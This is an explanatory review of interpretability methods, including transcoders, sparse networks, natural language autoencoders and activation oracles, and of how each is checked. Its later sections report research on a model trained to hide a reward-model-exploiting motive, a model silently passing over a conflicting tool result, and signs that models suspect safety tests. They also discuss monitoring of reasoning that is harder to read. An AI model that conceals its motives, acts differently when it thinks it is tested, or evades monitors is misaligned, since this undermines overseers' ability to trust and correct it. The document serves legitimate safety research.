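Intervening on hidden units can distinguish networks whose outputs match on every input. For example, network B, x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), and its mirror image, x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), both output 0 at (1, 0). If we force the ReLU unit in each to 0, B's output rises to 1 because its unit had been active, while the mirror image still outputs 0. Someone who used the mirror image's formula to explain B would have wrongly predicted that B's output would stay at 0.

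The interventions on Haiku are less precise than this. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original value because setting them to 0 had too little effect. They also usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the most effect. Some changes in other features follow automatically from how the experiment works, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

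In a more systematic test using graphs for 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed every feature in turn and compared the changes in later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also disturbed the original network and the local replacement model in the same way. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. A graph is therefore more trustworthy for links between neighbouring steps than for long chains.

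An explanation can pass an intervention test without being the only correct one, as Méloux and colleagues showed with a tiny network. In Haiku's arithmetic, too, the features affect the answer but may not fully explain it. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 but left the tens digit the same, which is consistent with the graph. But the features for particular pairs of digits look like entries in a lookup table, while other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry.

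Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations discuss this conflict in a joint account of attempts to repeat the work on open models. The attempts reproduced many of the original findings, but the researchers warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures such as the helix, because training rewards preserving information but not its shape. They also describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

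### Are transcoders rewarded for skipping steps?

A surrogate that matches a network layer by layer has less room to compute its outputs differently, but it still can. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this using a network with hand-set weights. Its four inputs, a, b, c and d, are each 1 or −1. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer applies network A's formula, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), to those two results, so it outputs 1 only if both are true.

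The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. A graph based on it would leave out the intermediate step, even though the real network can't produce the answer when the connection between its layers is cut. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the step, because first-layer features couldn't write to the second layer's output.

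The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of a feature's output weights, which grows with the square root of the number of layers the feature writes to equally strongly. A feature that writes to nine layers this way has about three times the weight length of a feature that writes to one, while nine separate single-layer features have nine times the length in total.

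In the blog post that first described this work, the researchers also look for signs of skipping in real language models. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders spread them evenly across layers. The researchers then studied how Gemma 2, a small Google model, continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The separate transcoders found general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the answer to "selling", and they had the same kind of effect in an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features, so its graph made the answer look purely memorised.

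The researchers accept that lookup tables are easy with 16 inputs but may be infeasible for language. Nobody knows the true computation in Gemma, so the cross-layer account could be right, but the verb features are good evidence against it because changing them changed the original model's output. One reader commented that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. This standard seems too lenient for deciding whether a model reasoned or memorised, since both can lead to the same answers.

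The proposed remedy is to penalize each layer's output weights separately. The researchers had not tried it, and a reader who tried it on another model saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged that cross-layer features make graphs shorter by merging repeated steps, but give the surrogate a different causal structure from the network's. On one prompt about capitals, the average path was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer features, compared with 3.7 with separate transcoders.

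Separate transcoders can be unfaithful too. Olah trained one to imitate a function that takes the absolute value of each entry of its input independently, and made one particular input appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature for that input, although the function treats it like any other. This lowered the sparsity penalty because one feature could replace three. The problem largely disappeared when Olah also trained the transcoder to match how the original layer responds to small changes in its input. Olah calls the results very preliminary, and superposition may make the same remedy harder to apply to real models.

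### Readable features in random networks

Circuit tracing relies on readable features, but sparse autoencoders also find readable features in transformers with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues measured this on the Pythia language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They had a language model describe each feature, then judge from the description whether marked words in a text activated it.

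For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. A control that received random noise instead of words scored close to chance. The scores probably overlapped because language is sparse, since most words and topics are rare, and a random network may largely preserve that structure.

Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, but in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect of abstract concepts. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in smaller models. Heap and colleagues conclude that researchers should routinely compare the features they find with those of a random network and measure how abstract those features are.

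This objection applies less to the Dallas experiment, because changing the Texas features changed Haiku's answer in the expected way. Readable labels alone could not produce that change.

### Tracing the network's own neurons

Researchers can avoid a transcoder's errors by studying the network's own neurons instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces effects directly between the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. Neurons had looked unsuitable in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used each MLP layer's output, where the contributions of many neurons are already mixed together. Using the activations before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, related to layer-wise relevance propagation, closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

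The tests used verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Leaving about 200 neurons unchanged and fixing all the others at their average activation preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Fixing only those 200 at their averages removed nearly all of it. The attribution method chooses the neurons using a simplified copy of the model, but the tests run on the original, so there are no error terms.

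Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas case. Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

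A different model and method gave similar results, which is encouraging, although the researchers chose the 23 neurons knowing which groups the earlier work had found. They also say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but selected the neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would apply the same gradient-based tracing to both. Arora and colleagues' results compare neurons with sparse autoencoders, so they don't show whether neurons can match cross-layer transcoders.

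### Training a network that is easier to read

Another option is to change the network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be 0, so each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense transformers that predicted code equally well.

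One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Fixing everything outside such circuits at its average value preserved performance on the tasks, while removing the circuits severely damaged it.

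A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the network close a nested list with only one bracket. The full network did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than high fidelity on ordinary inputs, because the researchers used the explanation to predict a failure before looking for it.

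*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work from circuits to single weights, because one weight can be part of many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. Each circuit the researchers explained in full took about a day of work, and they chose circuits that looked simple.

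To explain an existing dense model, they instead trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. They changed the value representing the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and the bridged sparse model is still a surrogate, so it may compute its answers differently from the dense model it imitates.

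## Can a plain-language account of a network's internal state be checked?

Transcoders and sparse networks have parts that are easier to read, but a person still has to label those parts and work out what they do together. A natural language autoencoder skips this step by turning an activation directly into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies the method to several of Anthropic's Claude models. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation in a large network, so the researchers check the descriptions indirectly, by testing whether a second network can rebuild the activation from the text alone.

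### From activation to text and back

The activation here is the list of numbers inside a language model at one layer and one position in a text. The autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of that model:

- The verbaliser receives the activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short passages about it.
- The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the passages, without access to the activation, and outputs a list of numbers of the same length.

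Training minimises the reconstruction error:

average over h and z of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is an activation rescaled to length 1, z is the verbaliser's text about it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers score the reconstructions by the fraction of variance explained, where 1 is perfect.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce texts that lead to better reconstructions.

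This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Training could lead the two parts to use a code that no person could follow. In some early experiments, the text did turn into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text in English in two ways.

The verbaliser and reconstructor get a warm start before the reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start alone usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

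The other is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows as the verbaliser's next-word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. A change of style therefore improves the overall training score only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

The descriptions are in fluent English because of the summaries and the penalty, so their fluency isn't evidence that they are right. Claude also wrote the summaries without seeing any activations, so they are guesses about what a model might be processing.

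The researchers checked whether the descriptions hid a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. This is good evidence that the descriptions really are readable, but it does not show that they are true, because paraphrasing and translation can preserve false claims as well as true ones.

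### What the descriptions have helped to find

The finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60% to 80% of the variance. Their descriptions also became more informative during training, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

The most useful result so far came from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

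This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This is strong evidence for the descriptions because the contents of the training data don't depend on them.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a problem whose answer is 491 and a rigged calculation tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the problem.

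The reconstructor also makes it possible to test a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The test had these steps:

1. Edit the description to replace "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. Run the reconstructor on both versions and subtract one result from the other.
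3. Add a multiple of the difference to the model's own activation at that position, and let the model finish the couplet.

The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of the other endings were incoherent. Fully replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Haiku 3.5 at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning rhymes.

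Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the edit might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference at a single position. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random change did.

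This is better evidence than the rhyme example, because the edit did not contain the answer it led to. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide the reason.

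An AI agent then investigated the model. To win, it had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the autoencoder but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

That is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. When they could search the text containing the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

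Some descriptions named the Oxford study, although it appeared nowhere in the text used to train the autoencoder. The verbaliser started as a copy of the target model, so it may already have contained information about the study. A description could then state a true fact about the model that was not present in the activation. However, an autoencoder trained on a later layer started from the same model and never mentioned reward models. This counts against that explanation, because it shows that the descriptions depended on which activation the verbaliser received.

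### How much of the text is true?

The descriptions contain many invented details. Some claims are about the text the target model was reading, so anyone can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 compare these claims with the text. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about themes matched the text, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details did.

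The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, the description produced for a passage about Korean historical records named a Korean chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several nearby positions were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for repeated themes and giving little weight to any single statement.

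They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell which claims in a given description were true. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant as the reconstructions improved, although training might be expected to reduce it if false claims help reconstruction less.

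### Starting from false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how much the result depends on Claude's initial summaries. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and changed only those summaries.

In one version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to add this to every description, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. In another version, the summaries expressed a love of Carthage through metaphors. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage. Reinforcement learning is therefore good at removing words that don't help to rebuild the activation.

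It was much worse at removing false statements. In the main experiment, the researchers asked Claude to write implausible summaries, then compared the resulting autoencoder with a normal one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in each autoencoder's descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

| Measure | Normal start | Implausible start |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
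| Plausible claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Fraction of variance explained after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two autoencoders rebuilt the activations almost equally well, although one produced plausible claims about eleven times as often as the other. As training improved the normal autoencoder's reconstructions, the share of its claims that were plausible fell by nearly two thirds. A score of 0.70 is therefore very weak evidence that the descriptions are true.

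One of the researchers' two hypotheses is that a few true words are enough for the reconstruction. Even when told to write implausible summaries, Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph, which concerns this word, matters far more to the reconstruction than the others. An autoencoder that started from final paragraphs alone reached 0.67.

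The other hypothesis is that the false claims themselves carry information. If Claude makes different false claims for different texts, the reconstructor can learn which claims go with which kind of activation. For example, a false claim about a cookbook could reliably indicate a text about exercise.

In a follow-up experiment, the verbaliser began by quoting the last 64 tokens of the text instead of summarising it. After reinforcement learning, it produced loose imitations of the text and explained about 0.67 of the variance, the same as a newly trained normal autoencoder. Very different descriptions can evidently explain the same share of the variance, just as networks A and B can reach the same outputs in different ways.

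These experiments used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual number of training documents. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder made far more true claims, but a different judge assessed it, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Its fraction of variance explained was 0.61, lower than either Qwen autoencoder's, which is further evidence that this score is a poor guide to whether the claims are true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026), whose website offers a public version of the tool, call invented content a significant shortcoming and ask researchers for benchmarks that are hard to game.

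### Picking out a state and saying what it does

A description could be wrong about the model even if every claim it made about the input text were true. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successfully reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

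In their example, a description says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and calls it "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, the score would not change if the part about softening bad news were deleted, or replaced with a false account that was equally useful to the reconstructor.

Network A is a small example of the same thing. It computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), so on the four binary inputs its hidden unit has an activation of 1 at (1, 1) and 0 otherwise. Suppose that for (1, 1) one verbaliser writes "both inputs are 1, and the unit has added them and subtracted 1", while another writes "both inputs are 1, and the unit has picked the smaller". For the other inputs, both write that at least one input is 0. A reconstructor can rebuild every activation perfectly from either set of texts, even though A never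 picks the smaller input (network B does something closer to that).

The deletion experiment doesn't address this objection, because it tested only claims about the input text. The edits are stronger evidence against the objection, because changing "reward" to "penalty" changed the model's answers in the direction the description implied. That would be surprising if the description had nothing to do with the choice.

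Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice, but point out that the state need not be a belief about rewards. It could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce a particular output, and either would respond to the edit the same way. They also note that the evidence comes from changing the model and observing its answers. The reconstruction score could have been just as high if the description had been wrong.

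This criticism of the score is convincing, but it is much less damaging to the method when researchers follow a description with an intervention, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. Whether the state is a belief or a representation of an instruction matters a great deal to a claim about what the model knows or suspects, though it may not matter to someone trying to predict the model's answer.

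One such claim is that a model suspects it is being tested. This matters because a model that recognises a safety test might behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic reports that, in a test of destructive actions while coding, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations showed signs of this suspicion in 16% of cases, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

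Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions of its internal state changed when they should. They compared descriptions from tests with those from real use, shifted the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and rewrote test questions to look more like messages from real users. The descriptions mostly changed as expected.

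However, as Šekrst and Geld observe, a state that represented only how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern. These checks show that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but not that it is a suspicion. The measure also misses cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own written text, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 positions from each long response.

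Šekrst and Geld add that independent checks are easiest for ordinary faults, such as the unwanted Russian, and hardest for hidden aims and deception, which the tool is most needed to find. They propose reporting claims that identify a state separately from claims about what it does. Researchers could then edit a claim about what the state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, they should mark the claim as unverified. If it changes, they can apply the difference to the model and test the claim against the model's behaviour.

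### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them, such as which language the text is in. Its training includes questions with known answers. For example, researchers might instruct a model to discuss paradoxes in quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about what the model is doing.

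Unlike a natural language autoencoder's reconstruction objective, the oracle's training rewards correct answers, at least to the training questions. But researchers can write these questions only when they already know the answers, so using the oracle to identify an unknown motive depends on it generalising beyond its training.

Oracles do generalise to some extent. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested them on tasks far from their training data and found that more varied training consistently helped. In one example, a model had learned a game in which it gave the user hints about the word "tree" without ever using it. The oracle identified both the word and the purpose of the game.

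A correct answer can still be misleading about the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and works out the answer from that text. Suppose the text describes a patient's symptoms, and the oracle correctly names the disease. The model may have identified the disease, or it may have represented only the symptoms, with the oracle making the diagnosis itself. The oracle would be marked correct in both cases, so its score can't distinguish them.

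The verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder is a full language model, so it can also draw its own conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think an oracle has an additional weakness, because the question suggests an answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian can guess yes, so a verbaliser that mentions Russian without being asked provides better evidence.

They found signs of this weakness in oracles they trained themselves. Rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%, and one oracle answered a question about bypassing electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names. The training procedure was simple and used a single set of questions, so better oracles may be less prone to such errors.

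The two approaches suit different stages of an investigation. Researchers can use an autoencoder to find a possibility that nobody had thought to ask about, and an oracle to answer a specific question about it with less work than reading many descriptions. They still need to check the model itself whichever approach they use.

### Use in monitoring

Demand for such tools is growing because developers can learn less from what models write. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

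The amount of computation natural language autoencoders require limits how widely they can be used. The May 2026 version generated about 500 tokens for each activation, which made it impractical to cover every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Monitoring every token during a large training run was infeasible.

By December 2026, Anthropic was nevertheless monitoring models in use with systems based on tools that translate activations into text. Its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Lindsey says the team's work has shifted more broadly, from seeking a complete account of a network's mechanisms to developing safety applications that could be useful within 18 months.
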